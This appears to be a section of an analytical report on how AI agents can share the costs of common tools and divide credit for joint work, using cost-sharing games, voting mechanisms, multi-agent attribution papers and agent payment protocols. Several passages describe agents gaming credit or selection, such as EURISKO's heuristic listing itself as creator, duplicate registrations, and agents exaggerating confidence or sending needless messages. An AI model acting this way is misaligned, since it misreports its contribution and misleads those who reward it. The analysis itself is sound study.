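| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Passes the stand-alone test |
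|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $6 | $6 | $6 | No |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | $1.80 | $5.40 | $10.80 | Yes, with these costs |
| Shapley value | $1 | $4 | $13 | Yes |
| Equal payments within the test | $3 | $6 | $9 | Yes |
| Equal savings | $0 | $4.50 | $13.50 | Yes |

The *core* is the set of all splits that cover the cost and pass the test for every group. In this example, A can pay at most $3, and A and B together at most $9, so C pays between $9 and $18. The core therefore rules out the equal split but still allows many others, and the choice among them depends on bargaining or a judgement about fairness. Small agents will prefer equal savings, and large ones equal payments.

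The core can also be empty. Suppose three agents share a hosted service, and each server costs $6 and can handle two of them. Serving all three takes two servers, or $12. By symmetry, the Shapley value is $4 each. Any two agents then pay $8 together, but they could leave and share one server for $6. Every other split has the same problem, because if each pair paid at most $6, the three would pay at most $9 in total. So some pair always has a reason to drop the third agent, who can then offer one of the pair a better deal.

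This happens because the third agent costs more to add than the second. *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) explains that the core can't be empty if costs are *submodular*, which means that adding a given agent never costs more when the group is larger. The Shapley value is then also in the core. The cost of a skill's text normally meets this condition, and the cost of a hosted service meets it until the service needs more capacity. A group could therefore probably agree on how to pay for writing a tool but still disagree on how to pay for the servers.

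The Shapley value is also hard to compute in general, because the number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent. It is easy in the airport game, where it takes only a division for each part of the tool. *Statistical Cost Sharing* mentions sampling methods that approximate it in some harder cases. (When agents work on a task together, just finding out what each one added is difficult.)

### Asking agents what a tool is worth

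Usage logs can show that C places orders through the tool, but not how much that is worth to C. If it's worth $5, the group shouldn't spend $9 on that part of the tool.

Suppose a new project costs $18 and is worth $10 to agent D, $7 to E and $4 to F. The total benefit is $21, so by Samuelson's condition the group should go ahead, for a net gain of $3. No agent would pay for the project alone, and an equal split would charge F $6 for something worth $4.

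A natural solution is to charge each agent in proportion to its benefit, about $8.57 for D, $6 for E and $3.43 for F. Everyone gains, and the payments cover the cost exactly. These are *Lindahl charges*, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Each agent pays a personal price at which it wants the same amount of the good as everyone else, though for an all-or-nothing project many other splits would also meet this condition.

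However, an agent can lower its charge by understating its benefit. If D claims $7.50 instead of $10, the reported total is $18.50, so the project still goes ahead, and D pays about $7.30. E and F have the same incentive. If D reports $8, E reports $6 or F reports $3 while the other two are honest, the project still goes ahead. If all three report these amounts, the total falls to $17, and the group abandons a project that would have benefited all of them.

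The *Clarke tax*, or pivotal mechanism, removes the incentive to lie. The agents agree in advance on equal shares of $6, report what the project is worth to them, and go ahead if the reported total exceeds $18. An agent pays extra only if its report changes the decision, and the extra equals the net loss that the change causes the others.

| | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the project | $10 | $7 | $4 | $21 |
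| Equal share | $6 | $6 | $6 | $18 |
| Worth minus share | $4 | $1 | −$2 | $3 |
| Worth minus share for the other two agents | −$1 | $2 | $5 | |
| Clarke tax | $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Total payment | $7 | $6 | $6 | $19 |

Without D, E and F would together lose $1 by going ahead, so they would choose not to. D's report changes that decision, so D pays the $1 in addition to its share. Neither E nor F changes the outcome, so they pay only their shares.

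D can't gain by lying, because its report affects whether the project goes ahead but not what D pays if it does. Any report above $7 leads to the same $7 payment. A report below $7 stops the project, and D loses a net gain of $3. F would like to stop the project and could do so by reporting $0, but it would then owe a tax of $5, the net benefit that D and E would have had. That is more than the $2 F loses by being honest. Each agent does best by telling the truth whatever the others report, so no agent has to guess what the others will report.

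F is still worse off than if the project had never been proposed, so it would rather not take part in the vote. The group has also collected $19 for an $18 project and can't safely refund the extra dollar. Suppose the three split any surplus equally. If E reports $5 instead of $7, the project still goes ahead, but D's tax rises to $3 and E's refund rises from 33 cents to $1. F could raise its refund the same way by reporting $2. If both underreport, the reported total is $17 and the project fails. Refunds are safe only if no agent can influence its own, for example if the money goes to somebody with no part in the decision.

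### Which trade-offs are unavoidable?

A cleverer formula won't fix this. Green, Laffont and others proved in the 1970s that no rule can always do three things at once:

- go ahead exactly when the project is worth its cost,
- make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others report, and
- collect exactly the cost, which is called *budget balance*.

The Clarke tax does not guarantee a balanced budget. Lindahl charges give users a reason to misreport their benefits, which often leads to the wrong decision. The theorem covers all possible combinations of benefits, so a rule may still balance the budget, encourage honesty and reach the right decision in a particular case.

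One way around the theorem is to require only that honesty be best for each agent on average, given what it believes about the others, rather than in every situation. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extends a scheme of this kind by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. The scheme leads to the right decision and balances the budget, but some agents would want to withdraw once they know their own benefit. Its designer also has to know what the agents believe about one another, which Hellwig calls highly implausible and which seems even less plausible for a registry open to strangers.

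The surplus from the Clarke tax is less of a problem in large groups. Hellwig shows that it tends towards zero as the number of participants grows, in a model where agents' benefits vary independently apart from a common influence. In a large group, a single report rarely changes the decision. But agents like F still pay a full share.

If every agent must be free to refuse, the charges leave a deficit instead of a surplus. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, show that only one set of charges then produces both honest reports and the right decision, provided that no agent receives money. Each agent pays the lowest amount it could have reported without stopping the project. D pays $7, because the other two reported a total of $11 toward the $18 cost. E pays $4 and F pays $1. Each agent gains $3, but the payments add up to only $12, so someone outside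 the group must supply the other $6.

Agents can also exploit this rule by colluding. If D and E both report $18, each appears willing to cover the whole cost alone, so no single agent's report appears to be needed. All three agents then pay nothing, and the outside funder pays the full $18. Separate owners would need to trust each other to try this, but one owner could register two agents. A registry that used the rule would have to know who owns each agent, as well as find an outside funder willing to pay whatever the agents don't.

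Voluntary participation makes a public good even harder to produce in large groups. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, summarises work by Rob and by Mailath and Postlewaite, who found conditions under which the chance of producing a public good approaches zero as the group grows. An agent in a large group knows that its report will hardly ever decide whether the good is produced, so it can claim a low benefit, and the producer can't charge it more than that.

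Kambhampati studies a profit-seeking firm that protects itself against the worst cases first. Suppose a good costs 50 cents per member of the group and is worth $1 to some agents and nothing to the rest. If 90 of 100 agents want it, it is worth $90 in total and costs $50, but by the paper's formula, the firm produces it with a probability below 0.1%.

That result depends on the cost rising in proportion to the number of agents, which might be roughly true of a service that needs more servers as it grows. But a skill that costs $8 to write costs the same however many readers it has, so the cost per reader soon falls to a few cents. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether agents will publish skills.

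### Excluding agents that don't pay

All the rules for D, E and F so far give the project to everyone or to no one. A provider that can exclude agents can instead offer each agent access for an equal share of the cost. Agents that decline get no access, and the provider offers the remaining agents a new equal share, repeating this until everyone left accepts or nobody is left. Moulin developed this method, and Moulin and Shenker analyse it.

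Suppose the project costs $13 instead of $18. The first offer is about $4.33 each, which F declines because the project is worth only $4 to it. The next offer is $6.50 each, and D and E both accept. The payments cover the cost exactly, and nobody pays more than the project is worth to them. Nobody gains by lying either, because an agent's price depends only on how many others remain, and an agent that pretends to be unwilling loses access.

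The rule also resists collusion. The price never falls when an agent leaves, so a group can't help its members by having some drop out. Agents also can't gain by staying in at a price they don't want to pay, because they bear the loss themselves instead of a sponsor. Moulin and Shenker show that any rule with all these properties must work in essentially this way if it charges no negative prices and admits any agent willing to pay enough. The shares needn't be equal. The provider can use any formula under which no agent's share rises when others join, including the Shapley value when costs are submodular. Under the Shapley value, A, B and C would get opening offers of $1, $4 and $13.

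The drawback is a worse decision about whom to serve. At a cost of $13, the provider shuts F out even though serving F would cost nothing extra, and the group gains $4 when it could have gained $8. The result is worse at the original cost of $18. F declines to pay $6, then E declines to pay $9, then D declines to pay $18, so the project doesn't happen.

Moulin and Shenker also prove that, within this family of rules, Shapley shares have the smallest worst-case loss, but that loss can still be large. If the $18 project were worth just under $18, $9 and $6 to three agents, a different agent would turn down each offer until none was left, and the group would lose a net gain of almost $15. With ten agents whose values follow the same pattern, the loss would be almost $35, nearly twice the cost of the project. These worst cases don't indicate how much a typical group would lose.

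All this works best for a hosted tool. If the project is a text skill, F may well get a copy from D.

### Charging for access and for use

A provider of a hosted tool also has to decide whether to charge for access, for each call, or for both. Suppose the $18 tool runs on a server, and each call costs 1 cent in computation. In a year, A makes 100 calls, B makes 300 and C makes 600.

The efficient price per call is the serving cost, 1 cent. At a higher price, agents would skip some calls that are worth more than they cost to serve. But 1,000 calls at 1 cent bring in $10, which only covers the computation, so the provider recovers none of the $18. More calls don't help, because each one adds 1 cent to both the revenue and the computing bill. For a text skill that costs almost nothing to serve, the efficient price and the revenue are both close to zero.

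Spreading the whole $28 over the 1,000 calls gives a price of 2.8 cents per call. If 300 of those calls are worth more than 1 cent but less than 2.8 cents, the agents will stop making them. The provider then takes in $19.60 against costs of $25 and has to raise the price, which may lead agents to make even fewer calls.

A *two-part charge* avoids this by recovering the production cost through an entry fee and the serving cost through a price per call. If the provider uses the Shapley shares as entry fees, the results for the year are as follows.

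| Agent | Entry fee | Calls at 1 cent each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| B | $4 | $3 | $7 |
| C | $13 | $6 | $19 |
| All three | $18 | $10 | $28 |

An agent that has paid its fee has no reason to skip a call worth more than a cent. The totals are also the Shapley value of the whole bill, because additivity lets the group divide the production and serving costs separately and then add the charges. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Transportation Problems*, a set of slides on charging train companies for track, separates costs the same way. It treats building costs, which don't depend on the number of users, as an airport game and adds maintenance costs, which do.

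If the provider offers three versions of the tool at these fees, it doesn't have to ask agents what they need. C could pay $1 for the basic version, but then it couldn't place orders. The fee should also cover upkeep that doesn't depend on use, which makes it a subscription. When calls start to queue, the price per call should rise above the serving cost, and the extra revenue can help pay for another server.

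An entry fee can keep out light users, though. If each of A's 100 calls is worth 4 cents, A gains $3 a year before any fee. It would accept a fee of $1 but refuse one of $6, the amount if all agents paid equally. The provider would then lose a customer that could have paid its own serving cost and part of the production cost. To keep A, the provider could let agents pay 3.5 cents per call instead of the fee. A would take that option and contribute $2.50 towards production. B and C could then pay fees of $4 and $11.50, and both would still find the fee cheaper than paying 3.5 cents per call.

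Collecting fees also costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group that spends resources on monitoring and penalties produces the good less efficiently than one whose members contribute without them. If billing costs 50 cents per agent per year, it uses up half of A's $1 fee. It may be cheapest to let very small users use the capability for free.

### Adding exposure cost to the bill

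When only one user causes an exposure cost, the Shapley value assigns all of it to that user. *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs* (2014) gives the example of a parking fee at one delivery customer's address, which that customer alone pays. If one user's requests need an extra security review, that user should likewise pay for it.

Other exposure costs come from opening a tool to outsiders at all. Suppose A wrote the shopping tool for its own use and now has to spend $4 on checking the identity and inputs of anyone else who calls it. The checks wouldn't be needed if only A used the tool, but they would be if either B or C did. B and C therefore pay $2 each for the checks on top of their other charges, and A pays nothing towards them.

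When sharing a skill would lose its author business, the price of a copy can include that loss. In the earlier example of a heavy user with nine competitors, the agent kept an $8 skill private because each copy would cost the agent's owner 10 cents in lost business. If all ten users split the $8 and each competitor also paid the 10 cents, a copy would cost a competitor 90 cents and save it $2. The author would end up $9.20 ahead, compared with $2 if it kept the skill private, so it would share the skill.

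When a competitor wins a customer by charging less, the customer gains part of what the author loses, so lost business isn't a cost to society in the same way as a security check. An author may still need to be paid for lost business before agreeing to share. But someone deciding whether sharing is worthwhile overall, such as a regulator or the operator of a public registry, should count only the part of the loss that nobody else gains.

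Harm to outsiders counts as a cost too, as in the earlier version of Samuelson's condition. Suppose the project that D, E and F are considering would put $2 of extra load on the shopping site. The project should still go ahead, because its full cost of $20 is less than its $21 benefit. The users should pay the extra $2.

Making agents take the harm into account doesn't by itself compensate the victim. The group could include the site in the Clarke vote, with a benefit of −$2 and no share of the cost. D's tax would rise from $1 to $3, so D would pay for the full effect of its report on everyone else, including the site. But the site would still be $2 worse off. Giving the site the tax revenue would tempt it to exaggerate the harm, because D would pay more as the claim grew, at least until the claim was large enough to stop the project.

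Letting outsiders block the project until they are compensated has a similar weakness, because they can exaggerate the harm. In Rob's model, as Kambhampati describes it, a firm wants to build a polluting plant, and each resident can veto it and privately knows how much the pollution would hurt them. Suppose a project would give its users a net gain of $3 and harm three sites by 50 cents each. If each site demands $1.20, the total is $3.60 and the project fails, although the true harm is $1.50. It is therefore better for someone other than the victims or the users to assess the harm, for instance from traffic records.

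A reasonable starting point is to charge whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, since the charge then also encourages prevention. If the harm grows with each call, its cost should be included in the price per call, which gives users a reason to make fewer calls. The fees that Unbrowse lets registered sites charge work this way. If the harm comes from the tool's design, such as frequent automatic retesting, its producer should pay, because users can't fix that. Sometimes the outsider has the cheapest remedy. If a site can prevent $2 of harm by spending 10 cents on a rate limit, it should set the limit, but the users should still pay the 10 cents, since the site gets nothing from the project.

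Misuse is harder to charge for, because the provider seldom knows in advance who will do it. If one user in a thousand causes $500 of damage, an extra 50 cents from every user would compensate the victims. But the careless user pays the same 50 cents as everyone else, so the charge does nothing to prevent the damage. Holding owners liable for the damage their agents cause gives them a reason to be careful, if someone can identify them and they can pay. A provider could require a deposit from users it can't identify, but a deposit of $500 would turn away most honest ones.

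## How can contributions be measured when agents work together?

Users can divide the cost of a tool according to which parts each needs. When several agents make the tool together, they also have to divide what the users pay, and it is hard to tell from the finished tool how much each agent contributed.

Suppose agent A works out a site's endpoints, B writes the code that calls them, and C tests the result. The tool earns $12. Without testing it would earn $9, and without A or B there would be no tool. As with costs, the Shapley value averages what each agent adds across all six orders in which the agents could join. C adds $3 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so it gets $1. A and B are equally necessary, so they split the remaining $11 equally.

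A quicker method, called *leave-one-out*, credits each agent with what the group would lose if that agent left.

| Agent | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| A (endpoints) | $5.50 | $12 |
| B (code) | $5.50 | $12 |
| C (testing) | $1 | $3 |
| Total | $12 | $27 |

Leave-one-out assigns $27 of credit for a $12 tool, because A and B each get credit for all of it. It can also assign too little credit. If another agent had written the same code as B, the group would lose nothing by dropping either of them, so both would get zero.

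### Why exact measurement is impractical

In the cost examples, each group's cost was easy to work out. To measure contributions, someone has to run every possible group of agents to find out what it would produce. With n agents there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, which is more than a million for twenty agents. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but each sampled group still has to be run.

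One run per group isn't enough, either, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a group succeeds 55% of the time with a certain agent and 50% without it. Even after 800 runs with the agent and 800 without it, the difference would be only about twice its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

It is also unclear what should replace a missing agent. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose replaying the original run up to the missing agent's first turn. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages, while the missing one either stays silent or gives way to a standard model. The choice can decide the result. A planner may look indispensable next to silence and add nothing next to a standard model that plans equally well. (The paper is purely theoretical and reports no experiments.)

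Agents may use a shared skill months after it was published. Suppose A publishes its tool in January, and in June a stranger's agent uses it in a job worth $50. If that agent could have worked out how to use the site itself for 30 cents, A's tool added only 30 cents. Measuring this would require a record of the use and an estimate of what the agent would have done without the tool. The methods below avoid the problem by crediting agents only within a single task.

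### Letting the agents negotiate

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents bargain over what each contribution is worth. The paper's simplest example is an escape room. One agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Together they gain 9, and neither can gain anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent at the door therefore transfers 5.5 to the other, which leaves both with 4.5.

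Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan will help or harm the others, and asks for or offers compensation. After the task, each agent estimates its own Shapley value from the record, and then they negotiate their final shares.

The formula for this estimate is wrong. A Shapley value averages what an agent adds to groups of every size, but every term in Hua and colleagues' formula uses the loss when the agent leaves the full group. The weights add up to 1, so the result equals the leave-one-out value. In the escape room, both agents could claim the whole 9, and the bargaining must reduce their claims to what is available.

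Bargaining seems to help. In the escape room, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and succeeded only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. When they reasoned about compensation only before acting, they cooperated, but the first to reach an agreement often got too large a share. The full procedure brought the payoffs close to the Shapley split.

In a harder test, four agents fight a boss in a role-playing game. An attack earns the agent 2 points, while shielding or healing the group earns only 0.5, so agents have reason to neglect support. Hua and colleagues report damage figures for what appear to be three runs at each of three difficulty levels. The agents did enough damage to win in eight of the nine runs with the full procedure, but in none with ordinary negotiation. They also shielded one another far more often under the full procedure.

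The agreed shares were off by about 1 percentage point on average from the shares the researchers considered correct, while an equal split would have been off by only about 2 points. When the agents reasoned only before the task, their shares were off by about 2.4 points, which is worse than an equal split.

Bargaining can also reward the agent that argues best. In one project at a simulated software company, the agent playing the chief technology officer got 25% of the reward, although a benchmark based on its recorded output put its share at 5% to 12%. The programmer also got 25%, against a benchmark of 31% to 47%. In another project, the programmer asked for 40%, arguing "Without me, no app exists", and settled for 35%. A and B could each use the same leave-one-out reasoning to claim the full $12.

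Shapley-Coop sets how much reward agents transfer to one another, but the rewards are points in a simulation, and nobody has to make an agent hand over what it owes.

### Removing one agent's work from a recorded run

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses measured contributions to train a model. In its method, SHARP, a planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to answer them. One model plays all the roles under different instructions. A run scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To credit a worker, the software hides that worker's report, has the planner answer again and subtracts the new score from the original, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits.

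In one recorded run, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker found and reported the expected answer, 92%. Without that report, the planner guessed 85% from memory, so the worker earned a credit of 1.

The paper's example of a harmful worker is more troubling. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't exist yet. Without this report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", evidently the answer the test expected. The worker therefore got negative credit for a correct report, and no method of dividing credit can fix this because the underlying score is wrong.

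SHARP still improved performance. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on four sets of questions that require research in several steps. SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best competing method, which gives all the agents the same reward for a correct answer. An untrained team scored 26.34. On MuSiQue, the only set that also supplied training questions, accuracy rose from 47.00% with MATPO to 50.76% with SHARP. On 200 test questions, that is seven or eight more correct answers, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

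Rerunning the planner's answers increased the time per training batch from 684 seconds to about 1,345, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

SHARP calls its credits Shapley-based, but it also uses leave-one-out. If two workers find the same fact, hiding either report changes nothing, so neither gets credit. This may partly explain why about 83% of worker calls still had a credit of zero after training. Some of those calls were probably useless, but others may have been good work that overlapped. Giving overlapping work no credit may be acceptable in training, where the aim is to discourage unnecessary calls. If payment followed the same rule, both workers would go unpaid for a fact the team needed. SHARP uses its credits only for training, and one model fills every role, so there are no separate owners to pay.

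### Predicting contributions before calling an agent

Measuring an agent's contribution after it runs doesn't recover the cost of an agent that wasn't worth calling. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes estimating each agent's contribution before it runs and subtracting its running cost. A router, the program that assigns agents to a task, starts with an empty team. It repeatedly adds the agent that would improve the result most, and stops when the best remaining agent would cost more than it adds. If a second tester would find bugs worth 40 cents but cost 50 cents to run, the router leaves it out.

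Eslami tested the router on 500 artificial tasks with eight artificial agents. It called an average of 1.96 agents and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result after costs, while calling all eight achieved 38.8%. The test used no language models, and a formula set the quality of each team's work. The formula's settings also count heavily against large teams. Calling all eight agents subtracts 0.56 from the score for running costs and overlap, while even perfect work adds only about 0.89. The experiment shows that the router can find a good team when it has good estimates, but not how to get those estimates.

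When the estimates were noisy or the agents' contributions didn't have diminishing returns, the router achieved as little as 66% of the best possible result. The $12 tool shows why diminishing returns matter. A and B each add nothing without the other, so a router that considers one agent at a time calls neither.

Eslami also suggests using Shapley values from finished tasks to train a program to predict the values for new tasks. Under diminishing returns, an agent adds the most when it joins first and the least when it joins last, and its Shapley value lies between these two amounts. If the amounts are close, the router's own estimate is a good substitute for the Shapley value. If two agents can do the same $12 job, each adds $12 when it joins first and nothing when it joins last, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which agent the router considers first.

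Predicted contributions determine who gets work, and this may matter as much to an agent's owner as the price. Eslami mentions that contribution estimates could be used to set payments between providers, but leaves open how to do this with noisy estimates without encouraging agents to lie. Agents might exaggerate their confidence to get selected, avoid difficult tasks that would hurt their record, or send unnecessary messages to look useful.

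### Tracing credit through a transcript

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method meant to measure contributions from a single run. For each point in the final answer that earns marks, a language model reads the transcript and traces the point back to the agents that introduced, rewrote or combined the information behind it. The software then works out which sets of agents would have been enough to support the point, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the marks among the agents.

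In one of the paper's examples, agent B finds a piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E uses it in the final answer. E also has B's original, so C's version is unnecessary. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none. If either of two agents could have supplied the evidence, the method should divide the credit between them instead of giving both zero.

The researchers compared the methods with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, using three agents. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the agents matches the exact one, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship.

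| Method | Agreement with exact ranking | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.00 | 95.9 |
| Tracing one transcript | 0.81 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 | 54.8 |
| A language model judging the whole run | 0.48 | 13.7 |

Tracing was the most accurate of the methods that required less computation, but the test was fairly easy. The three agents worked separately, without building on one another's answers, and the researchers excluded scoring criteria on which their automated judge gave inconsistent verdicts. Tracing still made mistakes, such as failing to detect that two agents had each supplied enough for the same point.

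In workflows where agents do build on one another's work, there is no exact answer to check the credit scores against, so Jiang and colleagues damaged each agent's output and measured how far the final score fell. When the damage was moderate or severe, the ranking of agents by lost score correlated well with their ranking by credit (0.87 on average). The exceptions included agents that contributed little but could ruin the result when their output was wrong, so an agent with little credit may still need careful checking.

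Tracing a transcript shows which agent supplied a fact but, unlike rerunning groups, it doesn't show whether another agent would have supplied it a moment later. An agent could therefore get credit for quickly stating the obvious. The paper uses the scores to diagnose how a team works, not to set payments or training signals.

### Collecting extra credit with a second identity

Measurement errors matter more once agents or their owners can profit from them. Suppose P and Q each offer a tool that does the same job, and either tool alone yields a value of 12. Whichever joins first adds 12 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 6.

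Now P registers the same tool again under another name. There appear to be three identical producers, and each gets 4. P's owner collects 8 of the 12, although nothing about the tools has changed.

| Registered producers | P's owner gets | Q's owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Q alone | 0 | 12 |
| P and Q | 6 | 6 |
| P under two names, and Q | 8 | 4 |
| P under five names, and Q | 10 | 2 |

The credits always add up to 12, so checking the total doesn't reveal that someone has registered extra names. Q's owner can restore the even split by registering more names too, but this leaves the registry full of duplicates.

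The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which agents could join, including those where a copy comes before the original, so a copy of Q's tool gets half of Q's credit. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit, which would be true if the duplicate always joined last. Counting only the order in which the tools actually appeared would leave the copier with nothing, but agents would then race to register first.

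With leave-one-out, the duplicates get nothing, but neither does Q. A competitor could wipe out Q's credit of 12 simply by publishing a copy.

Registering agents under extra names can lower or raise their owner's share. Suppose P and Q do different halves of a job worth 12, so each gets 6. If P registers a spare copy of itself, Q becomes harder to replace than either copy, and P's owner gets only 4. But if P splits its half into two essential parts and registers each under a separate name, there are three essential producers with 4 each, and P's owner gets 8. An owner that can choose how to present its work can therefore pick the division that gives it the larger share.

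Crediting owners instead of agents would restore the split of 6 and 6, if the registry could tell which agents share an owner. (This depends on identity systems, which have problems of their own.)

### Claiming credit for other agents' work

An early case of false credit comes from EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and war games. It consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which created and judged other heuristics. The program scored each heuristic for "interestingness" and gave more processor time to those with higher scores.

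Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, describe a heuristic in Lenat's program that got the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of the heuristics the program had judged interesting. It was then scored as interesting itself because it appeared to have created so many interesting things. Lenat dealt with such problems by adjusting heuristics by hand and protecting some from change, but the protected parts of the program could no longer improve.

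Miller and Drexler blame the heuristics' ability to award interestingness without giving anything up. They argue that banning heuristics from rewarding themselves wouldn't be enough, because they could reward one another. They propose a conserved currency, in which the payer loses as much as the recipient gains. Heuristics would pay for processor time and for one another's services. The price of a service would include a royalty for its creators.

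This does stop heuristics from creating rewards out of nothing. Suppose two heuristics start with $10 each, spend $1 each per round on processor time, and do nothing except pay each other. However much they pay each other, their combined money falls by $2 per round and runs out after ten rounds. A group of any size would run out of money in the same way unless someone outside the group paid its members.

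False authorship is different, because the money comes from real users. Suppose G writes a useful heuristic that earns $10 in royalties, and H adds its name to the list of creators. H then collects $5 that would have gone to G. The currency is conserved, the users get what they paid for, and H stays solvent for as long as G's work sells. The only improvement is that the false claim now costs G money, which gives G a reason to object if it notices. P's second identity passes the same test, since it also only redistributes money that users have paid.

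Other parts of the proposal do more to protect G. Under Miller and Drexler's rules, no program can change what another program owns, so H couldn't add its name to G's list. Heuristics that create something together agree in advance how to split the royalties, much like stockholders. These rules would have blocked EURISKO's self-promoting heuristic even without a currency, provided they covered the list of creators.

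H could still copy G's heuristic and sell it as its own. Miller and Drexler's rule on trademarks doesn't prevent this, because it only stops H from selling its own work under G's name. They acknowledge that fraud would remain a problem and expect wary buyers to drive out dishonest sellers. But buyers check whether a tool works, and H's copy would pass that check because it works as well as G's original.

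Royalties also partly solve the problem of delayed use, since a skill's author gets paid whenever somebody uses it, however much later. But this works only if the registry records the use, and an agent that reads a skill and writes its own version may leave no record.

If agents agree on their shares before the work starts, they don't have to measure every contribution afterwards. Users' payments determine the total to be divided. The agents would still need some idea of what each is likely to add. Estimates from earlier jobs could help them negotiate, as long as no agent can raise its own estimate by registering an additional name.

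## Do the remedies of human economies work among AI agents?

People limit free riding by charging for access, swapping favours, avoiding known cheats, agreeing on common rules, or getting a government or a donor to pay. These remedies rely on facts about people that may not hold for agents. An owner can copy an agent in seconds, run a thousand instances of it and delete any that get a bad reputation. The owner also pays any fines, so they don't hurt the agent as they would a person.

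### Charging for each call

A cinema can sell tickets because checking a ticket costs far less than the seat is worth. A hosted tool can charge for use in the same way if billing is cheap. *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler's 1988 paper on computational markets, suggests that many public goods could become marketable if producers sold a service based on their information instead of the information itself. The author of a skill could keep the text on a server, answer requests, and charge users the cost of running it plus a royalty. The author could then exclude people who don't pay, but each use would have to be served and billed, whereas copying the text costs almost nothing.

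Small payments have a poor history among people, partly because of card fees and partly because, as Nick Szabo described in 1999, deciding whether a web page is worth a cent takes more attention than a cent is worth. Deciding costs less for an agent, but it isn't free. An agent that generates 500 tokens while considering a purchase, at $10 per million tokens, spends half a cent on the decision.

Several protocols now let agents pay without an account or a human's approval. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. When an agent requests data that costs money, the server returns the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token tied to the dollar, and the server delivers the data. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) puts the cost of settling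 such a payment on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, at less than a cent, whereas the minimum fee for a card payment is 30 cents, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026).

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a price-lookup tool. Each call is worth 0.4 cents to the agent and costs the provider 0.1 cents to serve, so the calls create a total gain of 30 cents. Suppose also, as in the table, that a blockchain payment costs half a cent.

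| How the agent pays | Cost of collecting | What remains of the 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| By card, for each call | $30 | −$29.70 |
| By card, once for all 100 calls | 30 cents | Nothing |
| By blockchain, for each call | 50 cents | −20 cents |
| By blockchain, once for all 100 calls | 0.5 cents | 29.5 cents |
| No charge | Nothing | 30 cents, but the provider loses 10 cents |

Settling once for many calls solves most of the problem. The Machine Payments Protocol, Stripe and Tempo's rival to x402, has sessions for this purpose. Dune, a data company that sells queries through the protocol, explains that an agent authorises a spending limit once and then pays for each call without a separate blockchain transaction. The limit also caps what an owner can lose if the agent malfunctions. But an agent that needs a single call from each of 100 providers still has to make 100 payments, and metering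 would then cost more than the calls are worth.

Agents, or at least programs, now make many small payments. FintecDaily reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 165 million x402 payments, worth over $50 million, by September 2026, and that 87% of the payments it examined were between 0.01 and 10 cents. Estimates of the total value vary. TRM Labs, another analysis firm, finds $52.7 million across three blockchains, while Visa, which contributed to the rival protocol, gives an adjusted figure of $15 million. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports that x402's own website showed $24 million for one 30-day period, while an outside measurement showed about $3 million.

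*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why the number of payments can't be used to measure adoption. Intermediaries cover the blockchain fees, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls a payment. Someone who wants the protocol to look popular can therefore send money between their own wallets at almost no cost.

Calls to language models are the largest category of purchases in Chainalysis's figures, and a16z crypto lists browser sessions, image generation and web scraping at a cent per query. These are all hosted services that a provider can refuse to perform. The purchases show that exclusion and small charges can work for such services, but they aren't evidence that people who write copyable skills get paid. A cent paid to a scraping service also doesn't automatically reach the site whose pages it scrapes.

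Pay-per-crawl is meant to make crawlers pay the sites they visit. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began testing it in July 2025. A site owner sets a price per request, and a crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives a 402 ("payment required") code instead of the page. The scheme depends on crawlers identifying themselves and on Cloudflare recognising those that pretend to be ordinary visitors. An agent that works through its user's own browser is particularly hard to tell apart from the user. A single price for the whole site also means that a crawler pays the same for a popular page in a cache as for an obscure one that burdens the data centre.

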